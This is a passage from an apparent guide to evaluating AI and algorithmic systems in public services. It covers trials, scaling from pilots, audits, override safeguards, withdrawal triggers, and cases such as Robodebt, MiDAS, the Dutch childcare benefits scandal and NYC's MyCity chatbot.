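An evaluation that ended after six months would have reported the full 13 points. Kentucky isn't unusual. The American Constitution Society (2018) describes research finding that many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations that came with risk scores. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, found that judges varied widely in how they used such tools.

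The judges may have been right to go back, because a judge may know something that the score leaves out, such as a job offer or a threat against a witness. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare outcomes for similar defendants when judges followed the recommendation and when they didn't, including whether the defendants returned for trial and whether they committed new offences.

The way a system presents its output can matter as much as the prediction itself. Judges in Kentucky already had defendants' risk scores before June 2011. From then on, low and moderate scores also came with a recommendation not to require money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares the change in those cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation. The recommendation raised lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about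 50%, although it gave judges no new information about risk.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame with the legislature that wrote the policy if a released defendant is arrested again. The results fit this account but don't prove it. Some judges may instead have read the recommendation as an instruction.

The change also widened a racial gap. Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. An offline test of the score's fairness could not have detected this, because the gap came from the judges' decisions rather than the scores.

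### Overrides as a safeguard

Many rules for public-sector AI depend on a person to catch the system's mistakes, but that person can trust the system too little or too much. Clinical officers using AI Consult often failed to act fully on good advice, while physicians in another study came to rely on language models even when the models were wrong.

If Albright is right that a recommendation protects officials from blame, that protection could make their review of flagged claims a weaker safeguard in a benefit office. In Kentucky, the recommendation made it safer for judges to be lenient, but a fraud flag would make it safer for officials to refuse claims. An official who clears a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent has to explain why, whereas one who wrongly refuses an honest claimant can point to the flag. Officials would probably override too few flags, and honest claimants would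 be refused benefits as a result.

Overrides can also introduce mistakes, so an agency that relies on them has to count both the errors officials correct and the errors they add. Suppose a tool recommends the wrong decision on 50 of every 1,000 claims, and officials catch 30 of these, leaving 20 errors. If they also overturn 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, they add 19 errors, for a total of 39. If they overturn 4%, they add 38, and the total of 58 is higher than the 50 there would have been without any review. The agency may still have good reasons to keep the officials, since the errors they catch may be more serious than the ones they add, and claimants need someone who can explain a decision.

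The override rate alone can't show whether the safeguard works. Suppose two offices each review 100 flagged claims, of which 85 are honest, as with the fraud score described earlier. Each office clears 40 claims, an override rate of 40%. All 40 cleared by the first office are honest, but the second office clears claims more or less at random, so about 34 of its 40 are honest and six are fraudulent.

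Agencies can measure reliance more directly in two ways. They can plant fictitious claims with wrong flags among the real ones and count how many the officials reject. No claimant is at risk, and managers can tell staff that such tests happen without saying when. Agencies can also have officials record provisional decisions on a random sample of claims before seeing the score. Experts can then check whether any changes the officials made afterward improved the decisions.

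### Logs and thresholds for the evidence file

An agency should decide before the trial what it will log and what level of use counts as a fair test. For the benefits score and the maths tutor, the list might look like this:

| What to record | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Claims on which the official opened the score | 80% overall, and at least 60% in every office |
| Pupils who practise for 30 minutes a week | 60% of everyone assigned, including those who never log in |
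| Sessions with a mistake in which the pupil asks the tutor for help | Half |
| Planted wrong flags that officials reject | 90% |
| Correct recommendations that officials overturn | No more than 2% |
| Flagged claims decided in under a minute | No more than 5% |
| Gap between groups with the same score in how often officials follow it | No more than 5 percentage points |
| Hours of coaching at each site | No more than the agency would pay for everywhere |
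| Local changes to the procedure | A dated note of each one, and none to the essential components |

These figures are examples that an agency would have to adjust for each system. The 60% floor is based on Durlak and DuPre's finding that programmes often succeed at about that level of implementation, although their evidence comes from prevention programmes for young people. Each office has a separate floor because the overall average could be good even if nobody in some offices uses the system. The one-minute limit would make sense only if a proper review usually takes much longer.

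Small tests of reliance are imprecise. If officials reject 45 of 50 planted flags, their true rejection rate could be from about 79% to 96%. An agency that wants to be confident that the rate is at least 90% would need several hundred planted flags spread across its offices, and it should concentrate them on the mistakes that would hurt claimants most.

Logs can also change the behaviour they record. If managers use them to discipline staff, officials will learn to leave a file open for the required minute, then click through. It is safer to give individual records only to the evaluators and to show managers totals for each office.

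The vendor shouldn't choose the threshold for "proper use" after seeing the results, because it could try 20, 30 and 40 minutes a week and report whichever gave the largest effect. The main analysis should be intention-to-treat, so it should include offices that miss the threshold.

If use is high and the outcome doesn't improve, the agency has good reason to think the product doesn't work there, provided the trial was large enough. If use is low, the vendor can fairly say that the trial didn't test the product as it was meant to be used. The agency might then allow one more attempt, with a specific plan to raise use and a fixed end date.

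## Expanding from a pilot to a whole service

Suppose the benefits score passes its trial in ten offices, and the agency wants to extend it to all 200. The improvement in the other 190 will probably be smaller, because programmes usually do less well when they expand. Sometimes the cause is something the agency can fix, and sometimes the early result was an overestimate.

### Nudges in journals and in government

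A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) gathered 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. These nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

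DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a letter raises take-up by 2 points, and many teams test it in trials so small that only a result of 6 points or more is statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant results, every published estimate will be at least three times the true effect, even if all the researchers are honest. So most of the apparent shrinkage came from published estimates that were too high to begin with.

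Different kinds of nudge account for most of the rest. For example, some trials approached people in person, while others sent letters, which are easier for a government to use with millions of people.

Published studies of AI in education show signs of the same distortion, and an agency can introduce it into its own results. If it runs ten pilots and expands the most successful one, it is selecting partly for luck and should expect a smaller effect in the expanded service.

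### One contract, two employers

The nudge comparison involves different programmes, so it can't show what happens when a government takes over a programme that works. A trial in Kenya tested this directly. Earlier studies had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, renewable if the teacher did well. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three groups of 64. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, each school in the second got one through the government on the same terms, and schools in the third got none.

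Test scores rose by about 0.18 SD in the charity's schools. In the government's schools, the effect was close to zero.

The lottery made the schools alike, so unusual sites can't explain the difference. Measured differences between the teachers explained little of it, so weaker staff are an unlikely cause. The government paid its teachers later and made fewer monitoring visits, but only the late pay was clearly linked to poorer results.

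Politics probably mattered too. In October 2010, four months into the trial and a year before it ended, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues tentatively suggest that the dispute made teachers in the government group doubt that keeping their jobs depended on their performance. A pilot in 64 schools would not have caused this dispute by itself.

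The ministry also expanded a different programme from the one that had worked best. The largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations, came in schools that paid the teacher the higher of two salaries and trained parents' committees to oversee the teacher's work, though only 16 schools were assigned that combination. The national contracts couldn't be renewed, which removed much of the incentive to do well.

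Governments can still expand a charity's programme. Bold and colleagues cite mass deworming campaigns as a success, but a deworming pill's effect depends much less on how an employer manages its staff.

### Tutoring for fifty pupils and for thousands

After the pandemic, American schools spent billions of dollars on tutoring, partly because trials had found such large benefits. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. The average was much lower in large programmes:

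| Pupils offered tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

For US programmes judged by independent standardised tests, the gains in the two largest groups were 0.21 and 0.16 SD. These are still worthwhile, but the 0.16 figure is imprecise because only nine of the trials covered programmes with at least 1,000 pupils.

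Kraft and colleagues tested several explanations for why larger tutoring programmes had smaller effects. The evidence on selective publication was mixed. Results didn't cluster suspiciously just below the usual significance thresholds, but trials in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for other trials. Small programmes served a higher share of pupils who were from poor families or learning English, and these pupils may benefit more from tutoring. Programmes with over 1,000 pupils gave an average of 27 hours of tutoring, compared with 39 hours in those with 100 to 399 pupils. Adjusting for the measured features of programmes and studies removed only about 30% of the link between size and effect.

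Poor delivery probably explains some of the remainder, but most of the trials didn't measure it. In a study of eight school districts that tutored over 12,000 pupils, most of the programmes reached fewer pupils and gave them less tutoring time than planned. The average effects were 0.03 SD in maths and 0.07 SD in reading, and neither was statistically significant.

But good delivery doesn't guarantee a large effect. Nashville staffed its tutoring programme largely with its own teachers and got pupils to attend regularly. A study of more than 6,800 pupils there, which Kraft also worked on, found gains of 0.04 to 0.09 SD in reading and none in maths. One possible reason is that pupils without a tutor were getting other extra help.

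The average effect was 42% smaller in programmes with 100 to 399 pupils than in those with under 100. Among programmes that followed a set of recommended practices, including groups of three or fewer and at least three sessions a week, the larger ones had an average effect only 18% smaller. All these figures come from comparing different programmes, not from tracking one as it grows, so they suggest what to expect from expansion but don't measure its effect.

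### Tracing the loss to its cause

An agency can learn more from its own expansion if it varies one condition at a time, as the Kenyan trial did. Suppose the benefits score made decisions 10 days faster in the pilot. The agency extends it to 40 more offices, half of them similar to the pilot offices and half not. Within each half, a lottery gives some offices the same coaching as the pilot and the rest the ordinary amount. Compared with offices still waiting for the score, the improvements are:

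| | Pilot-level coaching | Ordinary coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Offices like those in the pilot | 9 days | 6 days |
| Other offices | 8 days | 5 days |

Recreating the pilot's conditions produces a gain of 9 days instead of 10, so the pilot's result may have been slightly lucky. Ordinary coaching reduces the gain by 3 days, and moving to different kinds of office reduces it by 1, so the agency would do best to spend money on coaching. Real results would be less tidy. Ten offices per cell couldn't reliably detect a 1-day difference, but they might well detect a 3-day one. To check for weaker staff, the agency can compare experienced officials with newly hired ones in the same offices.

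Effects on other people are easier to miss because they can fall outside the trial. Suppose ten hospitals share a scanning centre that can do 105 scans a week and receives 100 requests a week. An AI tool leads each hospital that uses it to request one more scan a week. A pilot in one hospital raises the total to 101, and nobody waits longer. If all ten hospitals use the tool, the total rises to 110 and the queue grows by five a week. After a year, 260 people are waiting, which adds about two and a half weeks to the wait for everyone who needs a scan, including people whose X-rays the AI never read.

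Ranking has a similar problem, because moving some cases up the queue moves others down. If flagged claims are decided 10 days sooner and the same number of unflagged claims 10 days later, comparing the two groups shows a 20-day difference, but the average wait hasn't changed. An agency should therefore measure waits across the whole service.

### What software copies and what it doesn't

AI avoids one of these problems. A programme that expands from 20 human tutors to 2,000 may have to hire less able ones, whereas the 2,000th school gets the same AI tutor as the first. But a faulty update can also make the AI tutor teach the same mistake about fractions in every school on the same day, while two human tutors rarely share a misconception.

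The conditions around the software in a pilot don't carry over automatically to the whole service. J-PAL lists gaps in devices and internet access, low trust, limited digital skills and weak state capacity as constraints on AI programmes. Sites also differ in coaching, time to use the tool and access to specialists who can act on its output. Pilot staff may also have been able to phone the vendor's best engineer for help.

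*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large national school system that ran into such limits. One estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs to identify those who may need a health referral. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but needed over six more months to get approval and access to collect data in more schools. The school calendar also restricted when the team could collect data. The project has reached about a dozen schools. Before it can expand much further, it needs data from a wider range of places, a legal basis for sharing information about children's health, and somewhere to refer the children it identifies.

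The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find those at risk of falling behind. It replaced an earlier idea that the team dropped because the data didn't exist. Before a wider launch, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a check against existing screening, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and a formal route to getting help. They also asked how the project would survive a change of leadership.

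From these cases, Legara and colleagues derive five questions for the institution receiving a system:

- Does it have the approvals, training and working routines to use the system?
- Can it get representative data and share them properly?
- Are there qualified people to review the output and act on it?
- Is there money to maintain the system after the pilot?
- Are consent, privacy and appeals settled?

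A gap may block a launch, limit it to a pilot or only require monitoring. Having no legal basis for sharing data could block a launch, while a shortage of training might justify limiting it to a pilot.

These questions are sensible and take little effort to ask. But the framework comes from two projects, and nobody has yet tested whether institutions that satisfy it get better results. Satisfying it also doesn't show that a system is worth having, because a school system could answer yes to all five questions and efficiently deliver a reading test that doesn't help anyone.

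### Chest X-rays in the English NHS

Hospitals in England have adopted AI that reads chest X-rays faster than researchers have gathered evidence on how it affects patients. In June 2023 the NHS announced a £21 million fund to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. Three months later NICE issued the guidance described earlier, which advised against using the software for clinical decisions until more evidence was available. There was too little evidence to judge the benefits, costs or risks. For patients referred by GPs, NICE had found no evidence on whether clinicians using the software were more accurate than clinicians working without it. It also warned that unnecessary referrals could overburden CT services.

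According to NICE, the fund was supposed to help fill these gaps through evaluations at the hospitals it paid for. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) studied the early stages. The NHS had planned for the tools to be in use by December 2023, but the first hospital trusts started in April 2024, and only 24 of 66 had started by that November. Buying the software, getting approvals and connecting it to local record systems all took longer than expected. Trusts without a project manager found it particularly hard, because clinical staff had to do that job on top of their own. Because of the delays, the researchers couldn't study the tools in everyday use.

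Trusts had to report a set of measures before launch and again after 3, 6 and 12 months. These figures will be hard to interpret because some trusts changed their reporting systems at the same time and a national lung screening programme was expanding. Some of these changes were reducing backlogs before the AI was switched on. The data on cancer outcomes were also incomplete.

Even the software didn't work quite the same way everywhere. Hospitals can adjust how suspicious an X-ray must look before the AI marks it as abnormal, and Ramsay and colleagues expected them to use this setting early on to control demand for CT scans. A hospital with few free scanner slots might therefore flag fewer patients than one with plenty, even with the same model.

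Woznitza and colleagues reported the randomised trial of X-ray alerts in March 2026. They found no clear effect on the time to diagnosis, and no significant difference in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis or how soon treatment began. They recommended leaving this kind of prioritisation out of similar NHS services. Yet eight of the ten networks of trusts that Ramsay's team studied had chosen AI partly to prioritise patients.

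Three months later, the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* announced another £20 million to take the "proven" technology to every trust by 2029. It said over 4 million patients had already received a faster diagnosis or all-clear. It cited "early data" in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously". The announcement mentions no comparison group and does not make clear whether the two figures cover the same kinds of case. By July, AI was supporting one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing "pilotitis"* (2026).

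The technology may still be helping. A four-day saving, if real, could matter more than the 13 hours in the trial. An earlier all-clear also spares people days of worry, even if it does nothing for those with cancer. And the trial didn't test whether the AI's marks help staff find cancers they would otherwise miss. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the AI had marked something on an X-ray that staff reported as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and staff had found something. Acting on more of the AI's marks might have helped some of them, but it would also have sent many healthy people for scans. The researchers know of only a few cases where staff had clearly made a mistake.

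This trial gives the NHS no randomised evidence on whether having the software leads to earlier treatment or longer lives, so calling the software "proven" overstates the evidence.

In November 2024, 42 of the 66 trusts were still waiting to start and could have served as a comparison group if the starting order had been random. The government can still randomise the order for the half of trusts that had no such tools when it announced the new funding.

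### A rollout in stages

The agency with the benefits score could expand from 10 offices to 50, and only then to all 200. The 40 new offices should differ from the pilot offices in ways that might affect the results. If the pilot used large city offices whose managers had volunteered, the agency should add rural offices, offices with poor internet connections or many claimants who use interpreters, and offices whose managers didn't volunteer. It can list offices of each kind and draw some at random, so that nobody picks the easy ones.

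The stage also has to be large enough to detect harm. If each office handles 500 claims a year, 40 offices handle 20,000, which leaves some margin over the 12,300 per group needed to rule out a rise of half a percentage point in wrongful refusals.

Before the stage begins, the agency should write down the effect it expects and why. Suppose the pilot cut the number of eligible claimants waiting over 30 days by 30%. Officials might forecast a 20% cut in the new offices because those offices will get less coaching. If the result is close to 20%, the agency has some reason to trust its forecast for the remaining 150 offices. If it is 8%, the agency has misunderstood something and should find out what before expanding further, even if 8% would justify the cost. It also matters who makes the forecast. In a 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that most forecasters overestimated the effects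 of government nudges, but people whose job was to run nudges were almost exactly right. The agency should therefore get forecasts from officials who have introduced software in these offices before, as well as from the vendor.

A capacity check should cover the whole service, because a pilot is often small enough for staff to absorb the extra work. The fraud score described earlier flagged 5,850 of 100,000 claims. If each takes two hours to review, the agency needs 11,700 hours of work, or about eight full-time officials. In ten pilot offices handling 5,000 claims, the reviews would take less than half of one official's year, and managers might not notice the extra work. The agency should do this calculation for everyone who has to act on the output, including interpreters and appeals staff. In the X-ray trial, hospitals did only 172 CT scans on the same day as the X-ray, although same-day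 scanning is recommended. Checking scanner slots would have cost far less than the trial and given an early warning.

The agency should also agree in advance on what would make it continue, pause or stop:

| Result in the 40 offices | Continue | Pause | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in eligible claimants waiting over 30 days | At least 20% | Under 20% | Still under 20% after one revised attempt |
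| Wrongful refusals | Below 2%, with a half-point rise ruled out | Below 2%, but a half-point rise still possible | 2% or more, or a clear rise |
| Typical wait for an official to review a flagged claim | Under 5 working days | 5 to 10 days | Over 10 days, with no money for more staff |

The worst result in any row should decide the outcome, so that faster payments can't compensate for more wrongful refusals. A pause needs an end date, and no new offices join during it while the agency fixes the problem.

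## Monitoring after launch and deciding when to retest or withdraw

Some effects of a system appear only once the whole service depends on it. If the benefits score seriously harms one claimant in 50,000, a trial with 20,000 claims will probably miss the harm. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year should see about two cases a year if it checks for them.

Conditions also change after launch. In a recession, the agency may get many claims from self-employed people with irregular incomes, and a score trained mostly on salaried workers may rank those claims inaccurately, which is a form of drift. Officials may check the score's output less carefully as they get used to it. Claimants may learn which answers get a claim flagged, and honest ones may leave out details that look suspicious. Vendor updates can again change how the score ranks claims, how officials check it, and how claimants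 respond.

Measured accuracy can sometimes fall because the service is working, which is easy to mistake for drift. Suppose officials phone the people whose claims the score ranks as most likely to be invalid and help them supply a missing document. Those claims then turn out to be valid, so the score appears to have ranked them wrongly.

### What each instrument catches

The rules described earlier often require monitoring but leave the method to the agency, which has six main options:

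| Instrument | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of decisions | The rate of wrong decisions, including ones nobody challenged | Rare harms, and errors that the file doesn't reveal |
| Appeals | Mistakes that an outsider has confirmed | People who don't appeal, and recent decisions |
| Complaints | Problems nobody predicted | People who don't know that anything went wrong |
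| Incident reports from staff | Breakdowns and near misses | Mistakes that staff don't notice or would rather not report |
| A small group kept on the old process | Whether the system still beats the alternative | Rare harms, and effects on everyone, such as a longer queue |
| Dashboards showing results by group | Gaps that open between groups | Very small groups, and traits that nobody records |

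Random audits have to include claims that the system didn't flag. Auditors who check only flagged claims will never find the ineligible ones that the system missed. The gap gets worse if the vendor retrains the system on the results of investigations, because those results mostly cover the kinds of claim that it already flags.

Appeals give an agency free expert criticism, but the agency might not use it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four Australian agencies responded to tribunal rulings and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from them. It recommends that senior executives get quarterly figures on how many decisions the tribunal overturns, how many cases the agency settles and how many cases applicants withdraw.

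An agency can improve its record by settling the cases it expects to lose. If 100 people appeal, the agency might settle 40 cases in the claimant's favour, lose 20 and win 40. It could then truthfully report that it won two-thirds of the cases the tribunal decided, although 60 of the 100 people got a better result by appealing. Appeals are also slow. In the period the ombudsman examined, cases about Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, took a median of 16 weeks from lodgement to resolution.

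Dashboards that check many groups raise too many false alarms, just as trials that test many subgroups produce false positives. Checking 20 groups every month at the usual 5% significance level produces about one false alarm a month. The agency can use a stricter level for most groups, or treat the first alarm as a reason to audit that group's claims.

Only the permanent comparison group described earlier, which stays on the old process, can show whether the system is causing a change. If wrong refusals rise as much in that group as among scored claims, the agency should look for another cause, such as a confusing new form. The agency also has to keep the old process in good condition. If it leaves that process to a few untrained temporary staff, the score will look better by comparison each year, though it hasn't improved.

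### An audit of 1,400 decisions

Suppose the trial put the rate of wrong decisions at 2%, and the agency wants to notice if it reaches 3%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that rise and is willing to accept a false alarm about 5% of the time. Because only a rise matters, it can use a one-sided test. The number of randomly chosen decisions it has to recheck is:

(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,400

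The 1.645 replaces the earlier 1.96 because the test is one-sided. The square roots measure how much chance affects each decision's result, and the 0.01 is the one-point rise.

If the error rate is 2%, auditors should find about 28 wrong decisions in 1,400, and if it is 3%, about 42. A sensible alarm level is 37. If the error rate were still 2%, chance would produce 37 or more wrong decisions about 6% of the time, slightly above the target because the alarm level has to be a whole number.

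If rechecking takes an hour per decision, each audit is most of a year's work for one official, so quarterly audits need about four officials. That is a lot of staff time, but in an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a one-percentage-point rise in the error rate means 1,000 more wrong decisions a year. The first quarterly audit after the rise has an 80% chance of detecting it, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of the first two will.

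The agency would need to recheck about 5,200 decisions to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%, but only about 390 to detect a doubling to 4%. The same 1,400 decisions would include about 140 from claimants who need an interpreter, far too few to detect a one-point rise in that group. The agency would have to draw another 1,260 from the group, or recheck a smaller number each quarter and combine the results over a year.

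These figures assume the 2% rate is known. Comparing scored claims with claims handled under the old process takes about 3,000 decisions from each group, because chance affects both rates.

### Why operating data can mislead

Agencies can misjudge whether a system works if they rely on data they already collect to satisfy regulators. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. California required companies testing such cars to report how often the automated driving disengaged. But companies chose different roads and conditions, so a low rate could mean a better car or an easier route.

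They describe four mismatches, all of which could occur in a benefit office. The first is measuring the wrong thing, such as treating fewer complaints as fewer errors when the agency has just made its complaints form harder to find. The second is ignoring how many chances something had to go wrong. An office with 30 incidents in 60,000 claims has half the incident rate of one with 10 incidents in 10,000. Third, data from simple claims may be a poor guide to complex ones. Fourth, whoever records the events can affect the count, because an office that encourages staff to report mistakes will appear to make more of them.

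Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that specifies the outcome, the number of opportunities, the conditions, the data source and the comparison before anyone interprets the figures. They haven't tested whether using one leads to better decisions, but a contract takes little effort to write and would stop an agency from presenting a fall in complaints as proof that claimants are better off.

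### Robodebt

Officials already had plenty of warnings about Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019, so better data alone wouldn't have stopped it. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits.

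Someone might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lose their job, claim benefits and correctly report no income for the second half. The Australian government would average their earnings over the whole year, giving A$500 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$6,500. It then demanded money back unless they could show otherwise. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

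The method had failed what amounted to an offline test before launch. A summary of the later Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation. That year a government lawyer advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging.

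After launch, the tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The department kept using it and didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The official who ran internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* reported that the tribunal had set aside 960 of 2,699 benefit debt decisions and changed another 132. These figures cover other benefit debts, and the tribunal can cancel a debt for hardship, so they don't give an error rate for Robodebt. But they were a good reason to audit a random sample.

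The department paused the scheme in January 2017, after heavy public criticism, and worked on practical problems. In April the ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful, about five years after officials received the first warnings.

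### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a $52 million system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) describes a system "programmed" to allow a payment to be stopped when information conflicted, which sounds like fixed rules, although some headlines have called it AI. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and that its error rate reached 93%. People lost their homes, had wages and tax refunds seized, or went bankrupt.

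The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines were automatic, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). A random audit of even 50 accusations would have exposed the problem, because at an error rate of 93%, about 46 of them would have been false.

The results of appeals were also a warning sign. A state auditor's review found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure would normally exaggerate the error rate, but here it was almost exactly right. The number of appeals was a less reliable guide, because many people got inadequate notice of the accusation and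 couldn't appeal in time. Lawyers for the accused also found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. The false accusations continued for 22 months, from October 2013 until August 2015.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a model that learned from data, although officials and a harsh repayment rule caused much of the harm. From 2013 the tax authority used the model's risk score to choose which benefit applications its staff should examine. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud.

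Parents who made a small mistake, such as failing to prove they had paid their own share of the costs, could have to repay the entire allowance, which for some families was tens of thousands of euros. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

In March 2017, a lawyer inside the authority warned that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. That August, the national ombudsman published a critical report on the same case, which involved 232 families, but the authority kept to its hard line. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019. The authority stopped using the risk score in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

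Parents kept losing their appeals because the court shared the authority's reading of the law, so counting successful appeals would have been falsely reassuring. An agency should therefore also examine how severe its decisions are. Many of these cases would have passed an audit that checked only whether officials had followed the rule, but recording the size of the mistake beside the size of the debt would have shown the problem quickly.

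### New York's MyCity chatbot

MyCity was a language-model chatbot that New York City launched in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. When journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it told them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city's small business commissioner had told a panel that government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time," but The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that the city left the chatbot running.

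The city added disclaimers and improved some answers. In March 2025 it extended the chatbot from business questions to city services generally. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and still didn't answer accurately and consistently.

A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while looking for savings, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the journalists' first report. Building its foundations had reportedly cost almost $600,000.

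Nobody knows how many people followed the chatbot's bad advice. The city could have found the wrong answers by checking a random sample of conversations, without waiting for complaints. A budget shortfall and old news stories led the city to withdraw it, so a city with more money might have kept the chatbot.

### Which updates need which tests

An agency can't repeat its whole trial for every update, but if it retests nothing, its evidence will soon be about a product it no longer uses. US medical-device law offers a compromise. Since 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application,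 as long as each update passes the agreed tests.

A plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner if the software still detects as many strokes in a fixed set of test cases. Using the software on children would normally fall outside such a plan and need a new application.

The approach suits public services well because the argument about what counts as a minor change takes place before anyone has an update to sell. Its weakness is that the agreed tests usually measure the model's performance, not what happens to patients. A benefit agency would have to add tests that involve its officials:

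| Change to the benefits score | What to repeat before using it |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer claims, with the same inputs and threshold | Offline test on recent claims, with results for each group |
| A new threshold for flagging claims | Offline test and a check that staff can handle the flags |
| A new source of data | Offline test, then silent running |
| New wording or layout on the officials' screen | Controlled test with officials |
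| A different model underneath | Offline test, silent running and a controlled test, then a random comparison of the two versions as the new one rolls out |
| A new use, such as stopping payments automatically | A new trial |

Even a change in wording can affect decisions. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the same risk scores came with a recommendation. Changes in the service can also make old evidence irrelevant. If a new law alters who is eligible, or officials get half as much time for each claim, the agency should retest even if the software hasn't changed.

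Replacing the underlying model is the hardest case because the agency may not control the change. A vendor may have built its chatbot on another company's language model, which that company can retire whenever its contract with the vendor allows. The chatbot's name and interface stay the same, but its answers then come from a model that nobody has tested in that service. The new model needs to be tested there even if it scores higher on benchmarks.

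If the vendor gives enough notice, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same live cases and have experts review only the cases where the two disagree. Say two versions of a fraud score classify 10,000 claims and disagree on 300. Experts find that the new version is right on 180 of these and the old one on 120. The new version makes 60 fewer mistakes overall, but it gets 120 claims wrong that the old one got right. Before switching, the agency should find out who filed those 120 claims, because they might all be seasonal workers or all use interpreters. Once the old model is gone, the only fallback may be to work without the system.

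### Deciding in advance when to stop

The agencies behind these failures had information that should have made them stop, but no rule that forced them to. A written list of triggers, fixed before launch, makes it harder to explain each warning away. For the benefits score it might look like this:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Auditors find 37 or more wrong decisions in 1,400 | A second official checks every refusal while auditors draw a new sample |
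| A court or tribunal rejects the method itself, not just one result | Suspend decisions that rely on it until the agency changes it or wins an appeal |
| Reviewers trace an eviction or a death to the score | Stop that kind of decision the same day |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the tested version or the old process |
| An audit is more than a month late | Treat it as a failed audit |

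The last trigger matters because an agency under pressure may find it easier to delay an audit than to fail one.

One failed audit shouldn't end a system permanently. If each quarterly audit has a 6% chance of a false alarm, an agency has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in five years, even if the system works properly. Withdrawing a useful system also harms people, so it makes sense to protect claimants immediately, confirm the problem with a new sample and then decide whether to withdraw it. If the group on the old process is doing just as badly, switching the system off won't help.

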